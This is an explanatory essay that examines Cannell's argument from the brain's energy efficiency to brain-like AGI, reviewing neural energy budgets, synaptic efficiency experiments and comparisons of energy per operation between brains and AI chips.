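# Brain energy efficiency and whether it means AGI will resemble a brain

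## What is the argument from brain efficiency to brain-like AGI?

The argument from brain efficiency is a forecast about the form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to the argument, hardly any practical machine could do the same work on much less, so engineers who want cheap AGI will build something that resembles a brain. *Brain Efficiency* (Jacob Cannell, 2022), a long essay on the forum LessWrong, contains the fullest version of the argument.

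Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency mainly because it affects how fast machines might pass human ability. If practical hardware could do a million times more computing per unit of energy than the brain, chips should keep improving for perhaps two decades after they first match it, and an AI that helped design them might make that progress much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, the first AGI will arrive when chips have little room left to improve, so machines will pass human ability more slowly. Cannell also concludes from the argument that anyone who wants AGI to be benevolent should learn how brains work, because neuroscience and psychology may help more than abstract philosophy and mathematics.

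Neuroscientists have a more practical concern, AI's energy use. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out that large models consume vast resources, while brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy. They want engineers to borrow the principles that make brains efficient where these help, but they do not recommend imitating biology for its own sake. This is advice to designers, and a much weaker claim than Cannell's forecast.

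### Basic terms

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron gathers signals from other cells on its branching dendrites and, when enough arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a fibre called the axon. The axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where the spike releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to send its own spike. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience, so they store part of what the brain has learned as well as passing signals on.

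A synaptic operation is the effect of one spike at one synapse. Researchers usually count it as about one low-precision multiplication and addition, in which the incoming signal is multiplied by the strength of the synapse and added to the receiving cell's running total. Artificial neural networks do much the same arithmetic, with stored numbers called weights in place of synapses, so people use this unit to compare brains and chips. By Cannell's figures, the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, which gives about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second.

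A watt is a unit of power equal to one joule of energy per second. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts and others put it at 20 or 25, but the difference matters little in a debate about orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ operations per second, the brain would use 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

A Pareto frontier is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. In Cannell's example, a designer with 10 watts can have either a huge, slow memory or a small one that works about a million times faster. Neither is better in both size and speed, so both could lie on the frontier.

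### The argument in four steps

Cannell does not number his steps. Put in order, they are these:

1. The brain is near the practical limits for irreversible machines (those that erase information as they run, as brains and all ordinary chips do) in energy, size, speed and circuit design.
2. AGI must compete economically under the same physics.
3. Efficient AGI therefore converges on brain-like designs.
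4. Such an AGI will need training and education somewhat as humans do, and may resemble a simulation or emulation of a human.

Most of the essay defends step 1, and Cannell's confidence varies with the measure. He puts the brain's energy efficiency within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of what a much smaller machine could reach. He thinks the brain is perhaps 10 to 100 times larger than physics requires, partly because it has to stay cool. Its signals are about a million times slower than a computer's, which he regards as a sensible use of a small power supply because it lets the brain use an enormous memory all at once. His argument about circuits relies mostly on vision. People recognise a picture in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence, and he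 infers that the brain uses close to the fewest steps the task allows. He grants that it is difficult to make strong claims about circuits.

He concludes overall that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimetres (set by the need for cooling) and a lifetime's training of about 10 billion moments of experience. This conclusion doesn't cover machines with different limits on power, size or training.

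The economic pressure in step 2 comes from the world's supply of power. Cannell estimated in 2022 that if researchers understood what remains unknown about the brain, they could train about 1,000 brain-sized agents on about as many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) in a month or less, for about $1 million. Each agent would draw a kilowatt or less, so the world could power billions of them. At 10 watts each, a near-future power supply would support up to a trillion. Cannell therefore expects the first AGI to run on GPUs, and hardware to become more brain-like later, as designers pursue the remaining hundredfold gain in energy efficiency.

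That timing softens his statement of step 3: "In worlds where brains are ultra-efficient, AGI necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like". (Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain, such as spikes or memory placed where the computing happens.) By the end of the essay he has replaced "necessarily" with "probably", and the claim is about what it would take to match the brain's energy use. Cannell also has a reason for step 3 that does not depend on the price of electricity. He thinks evolution and human engineering, though very different ways of searching for a design, have arrived at similar answers, because he regards deep learning, the method behind modern AI, as reverse engineering of the brain.

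He says much less about step 4. Extrapolating from the 2020 language model GPT-3, he estimated that a similar model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more text than a person takes in to match human performance. He suggested that developers could narrow the gap by teaching models more as people learn, using selected, informative material and words tied to sight and movement. Getting from a human-like curriculum to a human-like mind requires a further step, which he asserts more than he argues for in the 2022 essay.

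Cannell narrows the claim with two exclusions, which readers often miss because both are in footnotes. One covers what might be called mental software, the many-step methods that people learn and use to discover physical theories, invent learning algorithms or think about investments. He says culture and technology are still improving these methods quickly. A brain could therefore be near-optimal as hardware and still use mediocre methods, and an AGI on equally efficient hardware might think much better than people do, or quite differently.

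Cannell also leaves out reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, and quantum computers. Either could in principle use far less energy than a brain, but he judges that brain-sized versions are a long way off and will come after AGI on conventional machines. That forecast depends on more than physics.

In the footnotes, Cannell also limits the claim about circuits to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing, and accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at newer ones, such as multiplying large numbers. Much of the work people would pay an AGI to do is of the newer kind.

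### Four senses of "brain-like"

The word "brain-like" covers at least four claims, and the four steps do not support them equally.

| Sense | What the AGI would share with a brain | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Physical features, such as spikes or memory placed where the computing happens | Steps 1 to 3, through energy and size |
| Algorithms | The kind of computation, such as large networks of simple units with adjustable connections | Steps 1 and 3, through circuits and the success of deep learning |
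| Learning and upbringing | A long education from experience | Step 4, with some help from comparisons of how much data brains and machines need |
| Emulation of a human mind | The mind of a particular person, or something close to a human mind | Step 4 only, by way of upbringing |

A system can be brain-like in one of these ways but not another. A neural network on GPUs is somewhat brain-like in its algorithms but hardly at all in its hardware, because a GPU has to fetch most of the network's weights from separate memory. A whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, could run on ordinary chips. A chip that computes with spikes could run a program that is not at all human-like.

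Physical limits constrain hardware most directly. They also affect algorithms, to the extent that some move less data than others. They have very little to do with a system's goals or the experience it learned from. Cannell describes the mind as the brain's software, and he sets that kind of software aside when he measures efficiency. So if AGI has a human-like mind, the likeness will have to come from the experience people train it on.

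Even Cannell expects AGI to differ from a person in large ways. It would copy whole minds, share parts between them, expand some of those parts beyond the limits of a human brain and run at variable speeds. When he compares AGI to a human emulation, he means that it would think in a similar way. He does not predict that the first AGI will be a scan of somebody's brain.

### History of the idea

Reasoning from the brain's energy supply is older than the conclusion about AGI. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) estimated the maximum number of operations per second that the brain's energy supply allows. He took the brain's consumption as 25 watts and rounded this down to 10, reasoning that much of the energy does no useful computing. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. From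 the voltage and electrical capacitance of the membrane, Merkle calculated that each jump uses at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten watts could therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synaptic operations, he needed the typical distance between synapses along a signal's path, which he estimated from behaviour. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. If each synapse takes a millisecond, the signal passes at most 100 synapses in that time. Its path is perhaps 100 millimetres long, so the synapses are about a millimetre apart, and one jump corresponds to roughly one synaptic operation. He compared the result with an estimate based on the number of synapses (10¹⁵, at 10 impulses a second each) and with an extrapolation from the retina, and settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

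Merkle drew no conclusion about the form AGI would take, and he did not think the brain was near a physical limit. He expected mature nanotechnology to put the abilities of a billion to a trillion people into a single desktop computer. Cannell later used Merkle's figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre to argue that the brain is near such a limit. The figure equals 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometre, which he noted is only about twice the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, kept the energy method in its original use, as one of four ways to estimate how much computing would match the brain.

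Cannell wrote about the conclusion on AGI before he wrote about the physics. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a forum post from 2011 or earlier, he proposed raising communities of AIs inside simulated worlds, where they would believe they were human. He assumed, among other things, that a design loosely inspired by the brain is a reasonably efficient way to build AI, and that machines would gain greatly in speed but only a little in efficiency. He gave the whole argument in a few sentences in a comment from about 2015, in the thread *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*. There he called the brain a universal learning machine that is near-optimal for 10 watts, and inferred that any practical AGI would be "roughly brain like, similar to baby emulations", so the techniques people use to raise children safely would work on it too. When another user asked for evidence, he restated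 the claim in terms of the Pareto frontier, to cover volume and speed as well as energy.

At about the same time, Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) reviewed much of the same neuroscience and reached the opposite conclusion. He was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that thinking machines were a distant prospect because a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times what the brain uses. Sandberg replied that an AI built from scratch need not use energy the way a brain does. A person takes an hour to sort a list of a thousand items and a computer takes microseconds, because the computer works on a compact representation while the person relies on slow, general-purpose thought. He expected such an AI to use different and possibly very compressed processes, unless the human way of thinking happens to be the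 best one or the easiest to build. Cannell's 2022 essay in effect argues for that exception.

### Points of dispute

The essay drew most of its scrutiny in the spring of 2023, after Cannell used it to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had said the brain was about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. A forum member then offered a $250 prize for checks of the essay's technical claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the post announcing the awards, called several of the claims "radical".

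Some critics dispute the physics of step 1, as in the 2023 reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Others question step 2 and the relevance of energy, because electricity costs little compared with the value of the work an AGI could do, so a wasteful machine might still compete. Others dispute the inference in step 3, because many designs can lie on a Pareto frontier and the best one for 10 watts may be a poor guide to the best one for a data centre.

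## What does the brain spend its energy on?

Most of the brain's energy goes on moving ions, the charged atoms that carry its electrical signals. A resting neuron keeps its inside about 70 millivolts more negative than the surrounding fluid, with most sodium ions outside and most potassium ions inside. During a spike, channels in the membrane open and sodium flows in, then potassium flows out and the voltage recovers. At a synapse, the spike releases a chemical, usually glutamate, that opens channels in the next cell, and sodium flows in there too.

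These flows need no fuel, but pumps in the membrane then use fuel to push the sodium back out and the potassium back in. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and use one molecule for every three sodium ions they remove. A silent neuron also uses ATP, because ions constantly leak through its membrane.

### The cost of a spike

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated the energy used when an average neuron in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires one spike. He scaled up an earlier analysis of rat neurons, since human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, and arrived at 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. Sandberg takes the energy from one molecule as about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which makes the total about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike. About half of that goes to the currents that the spike sets off in other cells.

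| Part of the cost of one spike (Lennie) | Share | Joules, at 10⁻¹⁹ per ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Currents in the receiving cells | 52% | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sending the pulse along the axon | 33% | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The pulse in the neuron's own dendrites and cell body | 6% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Releasing and recycling glutamate | 9% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The same figures can be used to calculate the energy of a single synaptic event. Lennie put the average number of outgoing synapses per neuron at 17,500 and assumed that half of them release nothing when a spike arrives. Each successful event then uses about 140,000 molecules of ATP for the current in the receiving cell and another 23,000 for the glutamate, a total of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Sandberg uses a similar round figure of 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Both are well below the 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic operation derived from Cannell's numbers, because his calculation divides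 the whole brain's power, including upkeep, among the synapses.

Other estimates of the energy used by a spike are lower. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts it at 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, a tenth of Lennie's total. Akst reported in *Neurons don't waste energy* that sending a spike down an axon takes neurons from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, only a third of the energy assumed in the older model. If human cortical neurons are equally efficient, Lennie's estimate for the pulse alone, without its effects on other cells, falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules.

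Even the lower figure is much higher than Merkle's minimum for sheathed axons, the 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre on which Cannell relies. A sheath reduces the energy each spike uses and speeds it up, but takes up space. Lennie's average neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex, which he treated as unsheathed, and the pulse uses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre there. That is about 160 times Merkle's minimum, or about 50 times if the saving found in rats applies. Merkle's figure is therefore a poor guide to how much energy the brain uses to send spikes along axons within the cortex.

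### Energy budgets for the cortex

Lennie scaled up an analysis by Attwell and Laughlin (2001), who built an energy budget for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They based it on anatomical and physiological data, including numbers of channels and ions and the area of membrane. They predicted that spikes take 47% of the energy used for signalling, the currents that glutamate causes in receiving cells take 34%, maintaining the resting voltage takes 13%, and recycling glutamate takes 3%.

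This ranking changed after researchers found that spikes use less energy than earlier estimates had assumed. *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012) argued that those estimates therefore needed re-evaluation, and neuroscientists now generally regard the receiving side of the synapse as the largest consumer of energy. Lennie had already ranked it first for human neurons, because he assumed that they have more synapses than rat neurons and that those synapses fail less often.

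Lennie then estimated how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. He calculated from measurements of glucose consumption that the cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. Drugs that stop the ion pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so he assigned half of the ATP, 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules, to pumping. Maintaining resting voltages in neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of that. The remaining 3.9 × 10²⁰, shared among 19 billion neurons, is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

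Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster than this average, so most others must be nearly silent. Lennie counted ten spikes in a fifth of a second as a strong signal and calculated that the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal that strongly at any moment, even if all the rest send nothing. In a strongly stimulated visual cortex, where glucose use rises by about half, he estimated that between one in 25 and one in 63 could do so. He suggested that this limit helps explain selective attention, since the brain lacks the energy for all of its cortex to work hard at once.

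The limit of 0.16 comes from subtracting one large estimate from another, so it is less certain than the energy figures used to calculate it. When Lennie changed several assumptions together so that spikes used less energy or more energy was available, the sustainable rate rose to 0.94. Cutting the energy of the electrical pulse to a third, in line with the rat result, raises the limit from 0.16 to only about 0.22, because the currents in receiving cells use as much energy as before. Cannell's figure of one event per synapse every two seconds is within Lennie's range but is three times his best estimate. If the best estimate is right, the brain does fewer synaptic operations on its 10 or 20 watts than Cannell supposed, and each uses more energy.

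Hard thinking uses little more energy than rest. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed studies that tracked glucose consumption and blood flow in people at rest and during tasks. A brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025), or about one extra watt for a 20-watt brain. These methods miss the small amount of ATP that the brain makes from amino acids, but Lennie had also described total consumption as nearly constant, with energy use shifting between regions as tasks change.

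Learning also seems to take little energy. *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a review, estimates that at low firing rates, the chemical signalling behind changes in synaptic strength uses 4 to 11% as much energy as synaptic transmission. The brain therefore uses most of its power to keep a very large network ready and active. Anyone who compares a brain with a computer on a single task has to decide whether to count the brain's full 20 watts or only the one watt that the task adds.

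### Computation and communication

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, also divided energy use by purpose. They defined computation as the work a neuron does to combine its inputs until it reaches the threshold for a spike. Communication covered the spikes that carry the result down the axon and the release of chemicals at the far end. They estimated that computation in the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35 to 1. The 2020 preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, had given 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20 to 1.

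These numbers are far below the familiar 20 watts partly because they cover only the cortex and count only the energy stored in ATP, which excludes the energy cells lose as heat when they use glucose to make it.

The ratio depends heavily on how the energy is counted. In Lennie's breakdown of a spike, 58% of the energy goes to currents in receiving cells and the pulse in the dendrites and cell body, which roughly belong to computation in Levy and Calvert's sense. Across the whole cortex, his figures imply about a third of a watt for currents in receiving cells, a few times more than Levy and Calvert's total for computation, and only about a quarter of a watt for spikes in axons. Some of the difference arises because Lennie left out the long fibres that leave the cortex and return to it, and listed resting voltages separately. Sending signals plausibly takes more energy than combining them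 in a brain with so much wiring, but 35 is one estimate of the ratio, and others could be far lower.

If communication does use most of the energy, a machine that did the same arithmetic with less energy would save little overall unless it also moved signals with less energy. This is why Cannell gives so much attention to interconnect, the wiring between computing elements.

### Evidence that synapses economise on energy

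Neurons could send more information than they do. Harris, Jolivet and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, note that a neuron would carry most information at around 200 spikes a second, and that average rates in the brain are nearer 4. Synapses also fail often. Both facts make sense if natural selection favoured information per unit of energy over information per second, because each additional bit tends to cost more than the one before. (A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely outcomes.)

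Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015), in *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, tested this idea at the synapse where signals from the eye reach the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In slices of rat brain, they stimulated the incoming axons with spike trains that other researchers had recorded from retinas exposed to natural scenes. Only 19% of the incoming spikes produced an outgoing one. The input carried 94 bits of information a second, and the output carried 18 bits a second.

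The team then changed the strength of the synapse artificially. They recorded the currents that the input caused in the receiving cell and converted them into conductances, which measure how easily ions cross the membrane. They scaled the conductances to different sizes and replayed them through an electrode, using a technique called dynamic clamp. A computer reads the cell's voltage moment by moment and injects the current that a synapse of the chosen size would have let through. They calculated how much sodium had entered, and from that how much ATP the pumps would need.

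With larger conductances, the cells transmitted up to four times as much information, but their energy use rose faster than the information did. On average, they transmitted the most bits per ATP molecule at the natural conductance. At twelve times that conductance, where information peaked, efficiency was less than half its maximum. The most efficient conductance was the natural one in six of the ten cells, between half and three times the natural one in another three, and nine times the natural one in the last.

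The evidence is good, but it falls a little short of showing that the natural conductance is optimal. When the team fitted a curve to each cell's data, the most efficient conductance averaged 0.90 of the natural value, or 0.75 when they included the energy used by outgoing spikes. Neither average differed significantly from 1, but a modest difference would be hard to detect with only ten cells. The team also removed input from the cortex and blocked inhibition, the signals that make a cell less likely to fire, although blocking inhibition made little difference in their checks. Their energy figures cover only the receiving cell.

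A synapse that relays signals from the eye might be a special case, since one incoming axon can drive the receiving cell almost by itself. Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, therefore studied the next step in the visual pathway, from the thalamus to the visual cortex, where each axon is one of many and has only a weak influence. They simulated a cortical cell with thousands of background inputs, and information per unit of energy again peaked at the natural conductance. Recordings from rat brain slices, with artificial background activity injected into the cell, gave the same result. When they removed inhibition from the simulation, the peak moved slightly below the natural value. The optimum therefore depends on the cell's other inputs, and the recordings included only excitatory background activity.

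Stone's *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (2026) offers a theory of how efficiency falls as conductance moves away from its natural value. The theory starts from a rule, tested by Malkin and colleagues on five data sets, that a synapse's signal-to-noise ratio can grow at most with the fifth power of the energy it uses. If *G* is the conductance relative to its natural value and energy is proportional to *G*, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives the information per spike as ½ log₂(1 + *bG*⁵), where *b* is a constant. Efficiency is this quantity divided by *G*. Stone chose *b* to be about 142 so that efficiency peaks at *G* = 1. The resulting curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the 2015 measurements. The theory also predicts 3.58 bits per spike, close to the 3.6 measured earlier at the same kind of synapse.

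Stone's theory explains the shape of the curve but assumes the position of its peak, so it adds no independent evidence that natural synapses are optimal. He also points out that a synapse could keep noise as low as its energy budget allows and still waste energy.

Levy and Calvert found a similar match for the whole neuron. In their model, bits per joule are highest when the number of synapses feeding a neuron, multiplied by the fraction that transmit successfully, is about 2,000. They derived a similar number from anatomical and physiological data. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports that random failures to release transmitter saved energy in simulated networks as they learned to recognise objects.

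### Local and global optima

Harris and colleagues changed one property of a synapse and left the rest of the neuron as it was. Their result supports the claim that natural selection set the size of the current about right, given sodium pumps, leaky membranes, glutamate and spikes. It does not show whether a different mechanism would carry the same information using less energy. Similarly, a diesel engine may use half as much fuel as a steam engine whose valves are already set to burn as little coal as possible.

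Evolution can reach a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, without reaching the global optimum, the best design of any kind. It modifies existing animals, and no lineage could pass through a long series of worse brains on the way to a better one. Step 1 of Cannell's argument holds only if the brain is close to a global optimum, at least among irreversible machines that people could practically build. The neuron in Levy and Calvert's audit is near the maximum bits per joule under biological constraints, yet its computation uses about 10⁸ times the minimum energy physically possible. Measurements on synapses cannot settle whether any practical machine could close much of that gap, because the answer depends on physics and engineering.

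Efficiency also depends on what counts as output. Bits transmitted through a relay are easy to measure, but many of them may be irrelevant to the useful behaviour an animal needs. *The costs of axonal communication* (2007) describes two separate optima and raises the question of whether they are really distinct. The density of sodium channels in squid axons is about right for sending spikes quickly with little energy, and average firing rates in the cortex are about right for information per unit of energy. Even if each part of the brain is optimal on its own measure, the whole brain may not be optimal on any of those measures.

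Larger brains tend to have thicker axons and synapses that fail more often. Both changes reduce energy use in some way, but *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, which presents these trends, notes that they could be accidental rather than adaptive.

The most direct report of waste is that active brain regions get much less ATP than they could from some of their glucose. A cell normally gets about 32 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, 2 by splitting it and about 30 by burning the products with oxygen. *A functional account of stimulation-based aerobic glycolysis* (Theriault, Shaffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that active brain regions increase the splitting much more than the burning, although they have plenty of oxygen. Glucose that is only split yields about a fifteenth as much ATP, and the region exports the leftover fuel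 as lactate just when it seems to need energy most.

Theriault and colleagues hypothesize that splitting glucose, despite its poor yield, helps the brain by supplying ATP where and when thin axons need it. An axon 0.56 micrometres thick carries about ten times more information per ATP molecule than one ten times thicker, though at a tenth of the rate. The brain would therefore get less ATP from its fuel but use it more efficiently. Other organs can also burn the lactate the brain exports, so the body as a whole loses less energy than the brain does. Even if the effect were pure waste, it would not change the brain's total energy use much, because it is local and temporary and demanding tasks add only about 5% to that total.

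## How does the brain's efficiency compare with that of AI hardware?

A chip maker can state how many operations a chip performs per second, and dividing that number by the chip's power gives its operations per joule. The brain's power is known to within a factor of about two, but researchers do not agree on how many operations it performs. To count them, researchers have to decide how much arithmetic is equivalent to ions crossing membranes and chemicals drifting across synapses. Their estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, so any comparison with a chip depends mostly on which estimate it uses.

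### Counting the brain's operations

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers in a form like scientific notation. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this.

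Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations per spike received, since a simple model needs only about one and the rest leaves room for complications. He adds 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second per neuron to work out when it fires. The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range he thinks is plausibly wide enough to cover learning as well. Very detailed models of a single neuron could raise the total to about 10²¹, while noise and duplication among neurons could bring it below 10¹³.

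The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match them. Carlsmith's middle guesses are that this kind of recognition occupies 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computing as the network uses. Together these give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and his other guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he calls the guesses "very made-up". Estimates based on networks that imitate the retina are higher, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰, but he gives them less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

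The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound on its computation. If the brain worked like an ideal computer that erased at least one bit with every operation, 20 watts could support at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ if each operation erased as many bits as in present digital circuits. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain requires more computation than this bound, but he does not consider the argument conclusive, because the brain may not compute in steps that resemble a chip's.

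The communication method counts the signals the brain moves. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains that larger computers need more connections for each processor, so communication is a plausible bottleneck for something as large as the brain. The group estimated that spikes pass through the brain's synapses 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The eight leading supercomputers it examined could perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every connection they could follow each second. A brain with the same ratio would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith reported this estimate but did not check it.

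Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. These figures estimate how much computing power would be sufficient, and a better program might do the same work with far fewer operations. Carlsmith declined to call any of them the brain's "equivalent".

Cannell's range is much narrower, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. The lower figure counts one operation for each synaptic event. *Brain Efficiency* allows that an event may be worth several simpler operations, but always fewer than ten, so the total could approach the higher figure. Cannell leans towards the higher figure because, at that rate, the minimum energy needed for the synapses' arithmetic is about the same as the minimum needed to send signals through the brain's wiring. Computing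 that needs less energy than the wiring adds little to the brain's energy use, so he expects the brain to do that much. This inference assumes that evolution adds computing wherever it takes little extra energy, which is close to what the essay sets out to show.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that nobody knows how much of this activity thinking requires. Engineers can often delete many connections in an artificial network with little effect on its output, and the same might be true of a brain. Cannell replied that no system could do everything the brain does with several orders of magnitude less energy, at least on conventional computers. Counting synaptic operations cannot settle the disagreement, because it measures activity rather than useful work.

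### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared the brain with chips one operation at a time. (A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, is a multiplication followed by an addition.) He multiplied an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second by the number of synapses and divided by 20 watts:

- with 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.7 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² operations per joule;
- with 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

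The brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. In a survey of 170 AI accelerators (chips designed for neural network arithmetic), most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed that figure. Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to narrow, and perhaps close, over the next decade.

Newer chips have already narrowed the gap. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a rated peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 2.8 trillion per joule. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in August 2026, Zeke Hausfather puts the efficiency of Nvidia's B300 at 3.8 times the H100's at its lowest precision, which implies about 11 trillion operations per joule. Chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while a synaptic operation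 includes both, so a fairer figure is about 5 trillion. This is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, near the bottom.

His range could be too high. If Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second for cortical neurons held across the whole brain, the range would fall to 0.8–8 trillion, and the B300 would be near the top of it.

These are peak ratings, but real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and they need a server around them. A machine with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1,300 watts for each 700-watt chip, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025). Cooling and power conversion typically add 5 to 40%. The brain's 20 watts already includes its memory, its learning and the upkeep of its cells. A fair comparison of whole systems would therefore move the B300 back below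 most of the brain's range, though probably by less than a factor of ten if its arithmetic units are kept in use.

Carlsmith's wider range makes the answer much less certain. The table divides several possible counts by the brain's 20 watts and compares the results with the B300's peak of about 11 trillion per watt.

| Assumed computation in the brain | Operations per joule | Comparison with the B300's peak |
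|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's main range | 5 × 10¹¹ | Chip about 20 times better |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, his central estimate | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain about 5 times better |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the high end of his main range | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain about 500 times better |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, "an exaflop" | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Brain about 5,000 times better |

Popular articles often say that the brain is a million times more efficient than a computer. The number usually comes from comparing the brain with an exaflop supercomputer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Frontier, an American machine that passed that mark in 2022, draws roughly 20 megawatts. If the brain also runs at "an exaflop" on 20 watts, it does the same work with a millionth of the power.

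But an exaflop is a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Frontier's speed is also measured in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but neural networks don't. Using a B300 at low precision for the comparison instead of Frontier reduces the brain's estimated advantage from a million times to about 5,000 times. Also replacing the exaflop with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s reduces it to about 5 times.

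Engineers reached this near-parity in energy per operation without making chips work much like a brain. The B300 still keeps most of a network's weights in separate memory and runs on a fast clock. It resembles the brain mainly in using low-precision numbers, since a synapse's strength seems to carry only about 4 or 5 bits of information. Designers have so far had little reason to adopt the brain's other physical features, because energy per operation has fallen without them.

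### Energy per word

Measuring energy per unit of output avoids having to count the brain's operations. Olin-Ammentorp used words as the unit, since people and language models both produce them. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses about 6 joules per word. The figure ranges from 4 joules for a fast speaker to 12 for a slow one.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olin-Ammentorp assumed an average of two tokens per word and used published measurements of 12 models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs. The models used clearly less energy per word than people. A more common figure for English is about four tokens for every three words, which would make the models' estimated energy per word even lower.

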